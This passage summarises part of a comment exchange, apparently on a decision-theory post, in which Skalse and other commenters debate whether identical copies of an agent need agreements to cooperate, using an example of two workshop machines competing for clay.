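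Skalse replied that agents with any goals have a reason to cooperate when enforcing an agreement costs less than fighting, so the argument isn't specific to copies. The commenter answered that copies hardly need to trade, because they reason identically until they observe something different. Another commenter, Chris van Merwijk, pointed out that an agent may not know it has copies, may be unable to change its code before it observes anything, or may have a design that makes such a change difficult. For example, two workshop machines might first learn of each other after hearing their orders. If they update on those orders, each will try to take the clay.
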